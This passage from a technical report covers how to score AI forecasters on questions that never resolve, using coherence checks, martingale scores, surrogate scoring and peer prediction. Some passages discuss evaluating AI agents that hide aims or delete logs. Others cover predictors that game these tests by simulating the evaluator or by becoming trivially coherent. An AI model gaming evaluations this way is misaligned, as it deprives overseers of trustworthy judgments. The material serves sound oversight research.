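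To compare different kinds of contradiction on one scale, they imagine a market whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. If a bettor moves the price of a statement from *p* to *p*′, the bettor earns log *p*′ − log *p* if the statement is true and log(1 − *p*′) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For a statement at *p* and its negation at *q*, it is

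−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

If the forecaster gives a statement 50% and its negation 60%, the best bet moves them to about 45% and 55%. If the statement is true, the bettor loses 0.107 on the statement and gains 0.117 on the negation. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.096 on the statement and loses 0.086 on the negation. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Answers of 60% and 60% give 0.04. Answers of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by the same ten points as 50% and 60% but give 0.057, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. This suits a guardrail, for which the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

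Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with various prompts. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table gives the rule for each check and the correlation, across forecasters, between incoherence and the Brier score. A high correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

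| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(B), and ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) ≥ P(A) and P(B), and ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
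| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one of these correlations exceeds 0.9. Several are close to zero, and on the news questions the forecasters that did best on the negation check were, if anything, less accurate. A second measure, the number of standard deviations by which the answers depart from consistency, gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

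A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks and fails only the conditional, chained conditional and "but" checks. It fails the conditional check, for example, because 50% for A and 50% for B given A imply 25% for A and B together, not 50%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. This may be because checks that an uninformative forecaster can pass are weaker evidence of accuracy.

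Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model by making its forecasts coherent. For each question, their system generated logically related questions and put them all to GPT-4o mini. It then treated the answers as market prices and replaced the first with the price it would reach after a bettor had made the most profit from any inconsistency. If the model gave 50% to a question and 60% to its negation, the system would report 45% for the question. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used in the process, but didn't reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy.

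This is compatible with the proof that coherent repairs reduce squared error, because the proof concerns the total error over the whole bundle. If the answers are 50% for a question and 60% for its negation, the repair lowers the total by only 0.005, and the answer to the original question may get worse while the answer to its negation improves. An average gain that small could easily be hidden by other sources of error.

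### Stock returns, near and far

Models in 2026 still give probabilities that contradict one another. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave fifteen of these models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of two or three ranges, using a separate session for each of the 14 events.

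In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small change in either direction, but the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could trade at these prices using tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. Buying a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and selling a third of a ticket on the third would make 0.011 whatever the stock did. Andrews and Sarkar calculate the best possible set of bets on all 14 events and use the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake as their measure. For answers of 60% and 60% to a statement and its negation, this measure would be 0.10.

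The average profit ranged from 0.002 against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock prices in training. A model that remembered the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation without being evidence about forecasting ability.

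Adding notes that should have made no difference sometimes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Asking about all 14 events in one message made the answers almost perfectly coherent. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when it gives them together, but that does not necessarily make them more accurate. An evaluator using coherence as a test should therefore ask the related questions in separate sessions.

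Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the 0.0021 for the next day. The questions about later years had more complicated wording, which may explain some of the increase. Testing them took no more resources than testing the next-day questions, and an evaluator could use the same test on questions that will never resolve.

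### Changes of mind that the starting point predicts

Coherence also limits how probabilities may change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an employee is hiding something, and expects a report tomorrow that is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is 60%, as it should be. If the forecaster expected to end up at 70% on average, it should say 70% already. A Bayesian therefore expects its probability to stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property.

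He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this by fitting a straight line to a model's changes of mind over many questions:

change = β₀ + β₁ × starting probability.

The score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model is reinforcing its first opinion. With a score of 0.1, the average change is 8 percentage points higher for a probability that starts at 90% than for one that starts at 10%.

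He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o rated how strongly the reasoning supported each view along the way. Of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions, so the problem was smallest for forecasting, the subject with clear answers. Results were less consistent when two copies of a model debated each other.

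Using a second model, GPT-4o, as the judge probably doesn't explain these results. If it sometimes rated a starting opinion too high by chance, the next rating would tend to be lower, which would push the score below zero.

On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. He et al. say they did not demonstrate the same link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

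A score of zero is weak evidence of good judgment, since a forecaster who never changes its mind also scores zero. A nonzero score is ambiguous too when the forecaster receives new evidence, because a Bayesian's changes are expected to cancel out only according to its own probabilities, as in Dawid's theorem. If a Bayesian gives 90% to statements that are true only 60% of the time, real evidence will usually lower its probabilities, and its score will be negative even though it updates perfectly.

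### Training for coherence

Developers can calculate incoherence without knowing the answers, so they could use it to train a predictor on uncheckable questions. Andrews proposes using the profit from the best Dutch book as a training penalty, alongside other signals, but warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary language-model training leaves an incoherence that more data can't remove. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones. A perfect text predictor would then assign the claim a probability of 70% when asked formally and 30% when asked informally. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 30% and sell it at 70%, profiting whether or not the claim is true. The Scientist AI's Predictor should in theory avoid this, because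 it estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models towards the martingale property. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, seeing its earlier answers each time. The probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Using only common-sense questions, they trained it to start with the probabilities it would otherwise settle on. The drift fell sharply, and accuracy hardly changed when the prompt included five of the model's own earlier answers. The effect on calibration, measured by expected calibration error (ECE), was mixed.

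| Test questions | Untrained model | Trained, one earlier answer in the prompt | Trained, five earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.085 |
| Exams in many subjects (TinyMMLU) | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.157 |

Most of the figures improved, but two got worse, even though the training had removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

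Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a simulated bettor and penalized the model by the amount of the bettor's profit. The bettor looked for contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between answers to the same question in different formats. On new statements, the median violation of the negation rule fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons fell to about chance. The failed runs had become coherent without using knowledge, either by assigning 50% to everything or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but didn't match the facts.

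Adding a Brier penalty on statements whose truth the trainer knew mostly solved the problem. Eight of ten new runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, with 85% accuracy on new facts, compared with 83% for a model trained without the bettor. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, one run in four fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy's preprint has a single author and covers small models, but it matters for uncheckable questions because the fix relied on known answers, which a developer doesn't have for those questions.

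Training for accuracy seems to improve coherence more reliably than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made it more coherent on the ten checks, though it had not been trained for coherence. This would be expected if knowledge of the world tends to make answers consistent, while consistent answers can also have many other causes.

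### Whether the link to accuracy carries over

More coherent models have mostly had better Brier scores on questions that resolved, but researchers can calculate that correlation only on checked questions. An evaluator who uses coherence to judge which model is most accurate about uncheckable matters, such as hidden intentions, has to assume that the correlation holds there too. This is the same kind of assumption the evaluator was trying to avoid, namely that a model's accuracy on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

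The evidence so far gives little support for that premise. The correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on one set of checkable questions about public events and −0.36 on another. The Martingale Score was linked to accuracy in forecasting, but not clearly in paper reviews. The conditional checks did better, with correlations of about 0.7 or more on both sets of questions, but those sets resemble each other far more than either resembles questions about motives.

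General ability could also explain the correlation between coherence and forecasting accuracy, because stronger models tend to be better at both. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten coherence checks combined. If a stronger model also became better at working out what its evaluators believe, it might become more coherent about hidden intentions without becoming more accurate.

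Kato's lower bounds don't depend on any such correlation. The proof doesn't use the true answers, so the bounds also hold for questions that will never resolve. If a predictor gives an average probability of 80% to both "this agent intends to deceive its users" and its negation, its average ECE on the two questions is at least 0.3, however well calibrated it is on weather or elections.

Passing a coherence test still raises trust a little. In the earlier example, the checked record left "reliable everywhere" three times as probable as "reliable on checked questions only". Suppose, as a guess, that a predictor that is reliable everywhere would pass a coherence test on uncheckable questions 90% of the time, and one that is reliable only on checked questions would pass 60% of the time. A pass would move the ratio from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, raising trust from 0.75 to about 0.82. A failure would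 lower trust to about 0.43. The 60% matters most, and it should be higher if the evaluator suspects that the predictor is an evaluator simulator whose simulated evaluators think carefully.

Coherence tests become more useful when they connect an uncheckable question to something countable. Suppose a predictor estimates that 40% of a group of agents are hiding something, that 80% of those delete their logs, and that 20% of the others do. By the expected-evidence rule, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the agents should have deleted their logs. If the evaluator finds that 68% did, they can tell that at least one of the three estimates is wrong without knowing which agents were hiding something.

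The predictor could remove the mismatch by changing its other estimates. If it said that 95% of the agents that are hiding something delete their logs, and that 50% of the others do, it could keep its 40% and match the 68% exactly. The evaluator can make this harder by checking those two percentages in staged cases, where an auditor has assigned the hidden aims, as long as the staged agents delete logs about as often as real ones do.

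## Scoring forecasts that never resolve

Coherence tests compare a predictor's answers with one another. An evaluator can also score each answer against a substitute for the unknown true answer, such as a reviewer's verdict, the average of other people's forecasts or the output of a second model. The substitute will sometimes be wrong, so these methods all depend on an assumption about the substitute's errors.

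### Scoring against an estimate

Proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the outcome in a scoring rule with the evaluator's estimate of the event's probability. Under the Brier score, a forecast of *p* gets a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is the estimate. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is right on average, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² plus the variance of the estimate. The variance is the same for every forecaster, so the one closest to the truth still has the best expected score.

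The average of many forecasts is an obvious estimate of the true chance, but such averages tend to be too close to 50%, so evaluators often adjust them away from 50%. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) combines forecasts with one standard adjustment, which averages their log-odds and doubles the result. This turns forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% into an estimate of 85%. The three forecasters then get penalties of about 0.064, 0.023 and 0.003, so the one who said 80% looks best. If the true chance was 60%, this ranking is backwards, and an evaluator could not tell that from the forecasts.

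### Correcting a substitute with known error rates

Many substitutes for the true answer are verdicts instead of probabilities. Suppose reviewers read the logs of AI agents and judge whether each agent is hiding something. They miss 10% of the agents that are hiding something and wrongly accuse 20% of the rest. A forecaster who gives an agent a 2% chance of hiding something should expect the reviewers to accuse it with probability 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 21%. If an evaluator scored forecasts against these verdicts as though they were correct, the forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 21% instead of the 2% they believe.

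Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this bias. Let *S*₁ be the forecast's penalty if the statement is true and *S*₀ its penalty if the statement is false. Let *m* be the share of true statements that the substitute misses and *f* the share of false ones that it wrongly affirms. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − *f*)*S*₁ − *m* *S*₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*) if the substitute says "true", and

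[(1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *f* *S*₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*) if it says "false".

For a forecast of 0.8, the Brier penalties are *S*₁ = 0.04 and *S*₀ = 0.64. With *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.2, the corrected penalty is (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.7 = −0.046 when the reviewers say "true" and (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.7 = 0.811 when they say "false".

| If the statement is | Chance of "true" verdict (−0.046) | Chance of "false" verdict (0.811) | Average penalty |
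|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 10% | 0.04 |
| False | 20% | 80% | 0.64 |

The averages equal the ordinary Brier penalties, so over many statements the evaluator gets the score that the true answers would have given. The negative penalties on some forecasts offset the penalties that are far too high in the 10% of cases where the reviewers are wrong.

The correction makes individual scores noisier, especially when the substitute is poor. In this example, averaging over about 75 true statements brings the standard error of the penalty down to 0.03. If the reviewers missed 45% and wrongly accused 45%, the two penalties would be −2.66 and 3.34, and reaching the same standard error would take about 10,000 statements. If *m* and *f* add up to 1, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

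The harder requirement is knowing *m* and *f*. An evaluator could measure them on cases with known answers, such as staged ones. But the correction then assumes that reviewers make errors at the same rates on unchecked cases, and the evaluator was unwilling to make that kind of assumption about the predictor. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of staged deceivers but 30% of natural ones. A forecaster who gives an agent a 40% chance of hiding something would then get the best expected score by reporting 29%. Training a predictor on such scores would teach it to underestimate deception.

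### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any of the answers, by counting how often reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers with the error rates above judge each agent, and 30% of the agents are hiding something. A randomly chosen reviewer accuses 41% of the agents (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). Two reviewers both accuse 27.1% (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2²), and all three accuse 22.4%.

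The evaluator sees only these three percentages and has to work out three unknowns: the share of agents hiding something and the reviewers' two error rates. Exactly two solutions fit the percentages. In one, 30% of the agents are hiding something, and reviewers accuse 90% of those and 20% of the others. In the other, 70% are hiding something, and reviewers accuse 20% of those and 90% of the others. The evaluator can tell which is right by knowing whether more or less than half of the agents are hiding something. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more reviewers adds no information.

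This calculation, like the one for the three pump inspectors, requires the reviewers' errors to be independent once we know the truth about an agent. It also assumes that each reviewer has the same error rates on every question.

### Rewarding forecasters by one another's answers

Economists have studied the related problem of how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, each person's reward depends on how well their answer predicts somebody else's.

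Suppose an evaluator knows that reviewer B finds an agent suspicious with probability 70% when reviewer A does, and 20% when A doesn't. The evaluator turns A's report into a forecast that B will report "suspicious", using 70% if A reports "suspicious" and 20% otherwise, and gives A the forecast's Brier penalty. If A finds the agent suspicious, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.46 for a false one. If A doesn't, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.41. Honest reporting gives A the lower expected penalty in both cases, provided that B is also honest and the evaluator's percentages are right.

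But both reviewers can do better by calling every agent suspicious without reading the logs, which makes A's penalty always 0.09. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, since neither reviewer gains by being the only one to start reading. According to Liu and Chen, people in experiments have settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one. Later schemes use many questions and compare how much two people agree on the same question with how much they agree in general, so that giving the same answer every time earns less.

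Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% of respondents say that an agent is hiding something, and the typical prediction was 25%, each of them scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The 60% who say it isn't each score log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so respondents should expect their own sincere answer to be the surprisingly common one, even if they know they are in the minority. This holds only if the group is large and its members are rational, started from the same prior, and treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's.

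Reciprocal scoring, a 2021 proposal by Ezra Karger and colleagues, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. If each group believes that the other is seeking the truth from the same evidence, its best prediction is its own honest estimate. But the method discourages forecasters from using evidence that only they have. Someone who has seen a confession might be 80% sure that an agent's developer hid a fault, but would score better by saying 30% if the other group hasn't seen the confession and is likely to say 30%.

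*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to score forecasts whose outcomes can't be checked. People forecast in turn, and each person sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The final forecast is then used in place of the true outcome, because the person who made it had the most information. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is rewarded for improving on the forecast before theirs.

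Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, the next person says 70%, and the market closes at 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, that person earns 0.8 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. Saying 60% would have earned 0.10, and saying 80% would have earned 0.19. If everyone repeats the opening 50%, nobody earns anything. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if participants are rational, share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth, and if enough others forecast between each participant and the market's close. Other equilibria can still exist. The researchers describe the experimental evidence on schemes that work without verification as limited and mixed.

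These schemes give people a reason to report what they believe, but they don't make the belief accurate. Liu and Chen say the same of peer-prediction scores, which measure how closely a report correlates with other people's reports, not how accurate it is. Surrogate scores measure accuracy, but only if the error rates are right.

The Scientist AI's designers already try to remove any motive for dishonesty, so what its evaluator lacks is evidence that honest answers are accurate.

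### How well the scores track real ones

Liu and Chen tested their method on seven sets of human judgments about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The researchers knew the answers but left them out of the calculation. The table compares the actual error rates (missed true statements, then affirmed false ones) with the estimates from agreement. The last column is the typical gap (root mean squared error) between a participant's estimated and real Brier scores.

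| Questions | Actual error rates | Estimated error rates | Typical gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first set | 53%, 23% | 51%, 19% | 0.04 |
| State capitals, second set | 45%, 22% | 45%, 22% | 0.06 |
| State capitals, third set | 49%, 15% | 47%, 11% | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 49%, 45% | 35%, 31% | 0.09 |
| Skin lesions | 29%, 43% | 13%, 29% | 0.14 |
| Art prices, first set | 26%, 67% | 23%, 59% | 0.06 |
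| Art prices, second set | 13%, 61% | 13%, 57% | 0.07 |

The estimated scores showed roughly who was better at judging capitals and art prices, but a gap of 0.14 is large on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. The general-knowledge participants were close to guessing, since their error rates add up to 94%, but the estimates made them look fairly well informed. In a forecasting contest with over 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical questions, the estimated scores approximately matched the real ones.

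Wang, Liu and Chen used such scores for the less demanding task of picking out good forecasters. On 14 sets of human forecasts, they ranked people by one of five scores that need no answers, including proxy and surrogate scores, and averaged the forecasts of the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more). Across the 14 sets, these averages were more accurate than four established ways of combining forecasts, and the five scores did about equally well. This shows that agreement with others can identify skilled forecasters when the crowd as a whole has some skill. For questions without answers, an evaluator has to assume that it does.

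Replication Markets, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied surrogate scores to questions, most of which would never resolve. DARPA wanted confidence scores for findings in about 3,000 social-science papers, but researchers could afford to repeat only about 250 of the studies. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes surveys in which participants estimated the chance that each finding would replicate. The project calculated surrogate scores every month and gave prizes to the best participants, who would otherwise have waited about a year for the first results.

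The project combined the survey forecasts by giving more weight to people with better surrogate scores, and the combined forecasts correlated strongly with the prices in the project's own prediction markets. Liu and colleagues treat this as a positive sign but say they can't claim much without the true answers. The market prices also weren't independent evidence, because people in the same project produced both the prices and the forecasts after seeing the same summaries of the findings.

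The markets themselves used a method that needs no substitute for the real outcome. If researchers know the probability that they will repeat a study, they can divide the reward for a bet on it by that probability. A bet on a finding with a 5% chance of being tested pays 20 times as much if the test happens and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is the same as if the test were certain. The method works only if each question has some chance of being answered, and most questions about hidden motives have none.

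A 2026 preprint, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared the forecasts with 37 replications. Replication Markets had an AUROC of 0.76 and classified 73% of the findings correctly. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that about half of the 164 papers retested by the wider DARPA programme replicated, so the forecasters clearly did better than guessing. But with only 37 replications, the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The comparison also doesn't test whether the surrogate scores rewarded the more accurate forecasters.

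The same programme shows that a system can agree with experts without being accurate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested automated systems designed to predict how human experts would rate the findings. The systems matched the experts' judgments modestly well but couldn't tell findings that replicated from those that didn't.

### Borrowing calibration from another model

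A second model can also serve as the substitute. Companies usually train a pretrained language model further to follow instructions, and the resulting "instruct" model is often more accurate but more overconfident than the original "base" model. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use the base model's probabilities to correct the instruct model's, without using any known answers.

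In their example, two predictors forecast whether an investment will double in value. The first gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The second, the reference, always gives 50%, and the evaluator assumes it is calibrated. They can't both be right about the overall frequency, so the method shifts the first predictor's forecasts to 20% and 80%, the smallest change that removes the conflict.

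This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 as long as half of the investments double, no matter which ones. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that an improvement can be guaranteed exactly when the two sets of forecasts couldn't both be calibrated, and that the size of the conflict determines the size of the guaranteed improvement. A bettor could also profit from the conflict by trading with both predictors, as in the Dutch books.

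The guarantee doesn't ensure that the corrected forecasts are accurate, and it depends on the reference being right. If half of the investments in each group double, the corrected forecasts of 20% and 80% are both off by 30 points, compared with 40 and 20 before the correction. If only 40% of all the investments double, the reference is wrong and the correction makes the Brier score worse by 0.01. Kong and colleagues derive a version for imperfect references, in which the improvement is guaranteed only if the conflict is large enough compared with the reference's error.

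They tested the method on three models with 8 billion parameters. Each learned its correction from one set of multiple-choice questions and was then tested on another. The table gives the ECE, including for temperature scaling, which does use the true answers.

| Model and test | Base model | Instruct model | Corrected without answers | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exam questions | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
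| Llama 3.1, exam questions | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, exam questions | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, common sense | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, common sense | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3, common sense | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The correction removed between 47% and 87% of the instruct models' calibration error and hardly changed their accuracy. It worked least well on Llama, whose base model gave unusually many low-confidence answers and so provided less information. A dummy reference, which gave every option the same probability, produced much smaller improvements, so the base models were contributing information.

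The researchers had the answers, so they could tell that the base models were better calibrated. For new models, they recommend relying on prior knowledge or checking a small set of questions with known answers, but an evaluator can't do that check on uncheckable questions. Base models may also be worse references for those questions, because a model trained to predict text could be well calibrated about what people would write about a hidden motive but badly calibrated about the motive itself.

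### When the substitutes share a mistake

Agreement is good evidence only if forecasters would be unlikely to agree on something false. Suppose that in the example with three reviewers, 50% of the agents are hiding something, but all the reviewers learned from the same handbook, which covers only some methods of concealment. 30% of the agents show the handbook's signs, and all of these are hiding something. Each reviewer accuses 90% of the agents that show the signs and 20% of the rest, making independent errors in applying the handbook. The reviewers therefore produce the same three percentages as before (41%, 27.1% and 22.4%), and the evaluator calculates that 30% of the agents are hiding something and that each reviewer misses 10% of those, when the true figures are 50% and 38%.

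Suppose the evaluator uses these figures to score two predictors. One gives 90% to every agent that is hiding something and 10% to the rest. The other gives 90% to every agent that shows the handbook's signs and 10% to the rest.

| Predictor | Average surrogate Brier score | Real Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Follows the handbook | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The scores reverse the ranking, and adding agents or reviewers would only make the evaluator more confident in the reversed order. A predictor that simulates the evaluator would do very well on such a test.

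Shared mistakes seem to have affected Liu and Chen's data. In all seven data sets, the estimated error rates were equal to or lower than the actual ones, and the largest underestimates were for general knowledge and skin lesions. We would expect this if some questions mislead most people in the same direction, as a harmless mole that looks dangerous might. Liu and Chen leave correlated answers to future work.

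Shared errors are a concern with language models because developers train them on much of the same text and often tune one model on another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

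Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions and be right on 94% of those. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on 84% and be right on 86% of those. An evaluator who saw 84% agreement and assumed independence would estimate each model's accuracy at 91% instead of 80%.

Using substitutes that go wrong for different reasons would help, as it did when physicists compared thermometers based on different physical effects. An evaluator might combine a language model's verdict with an access log and a probe of the agent's neural network. But substitutes whose errors are weakly correlated on checked questions may have strongly correlated errors on unchecked ones. If human reviewers and language models both learned what deception looks like from cases that were discovered, they may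 both miss kinds that have gone undiscovered.
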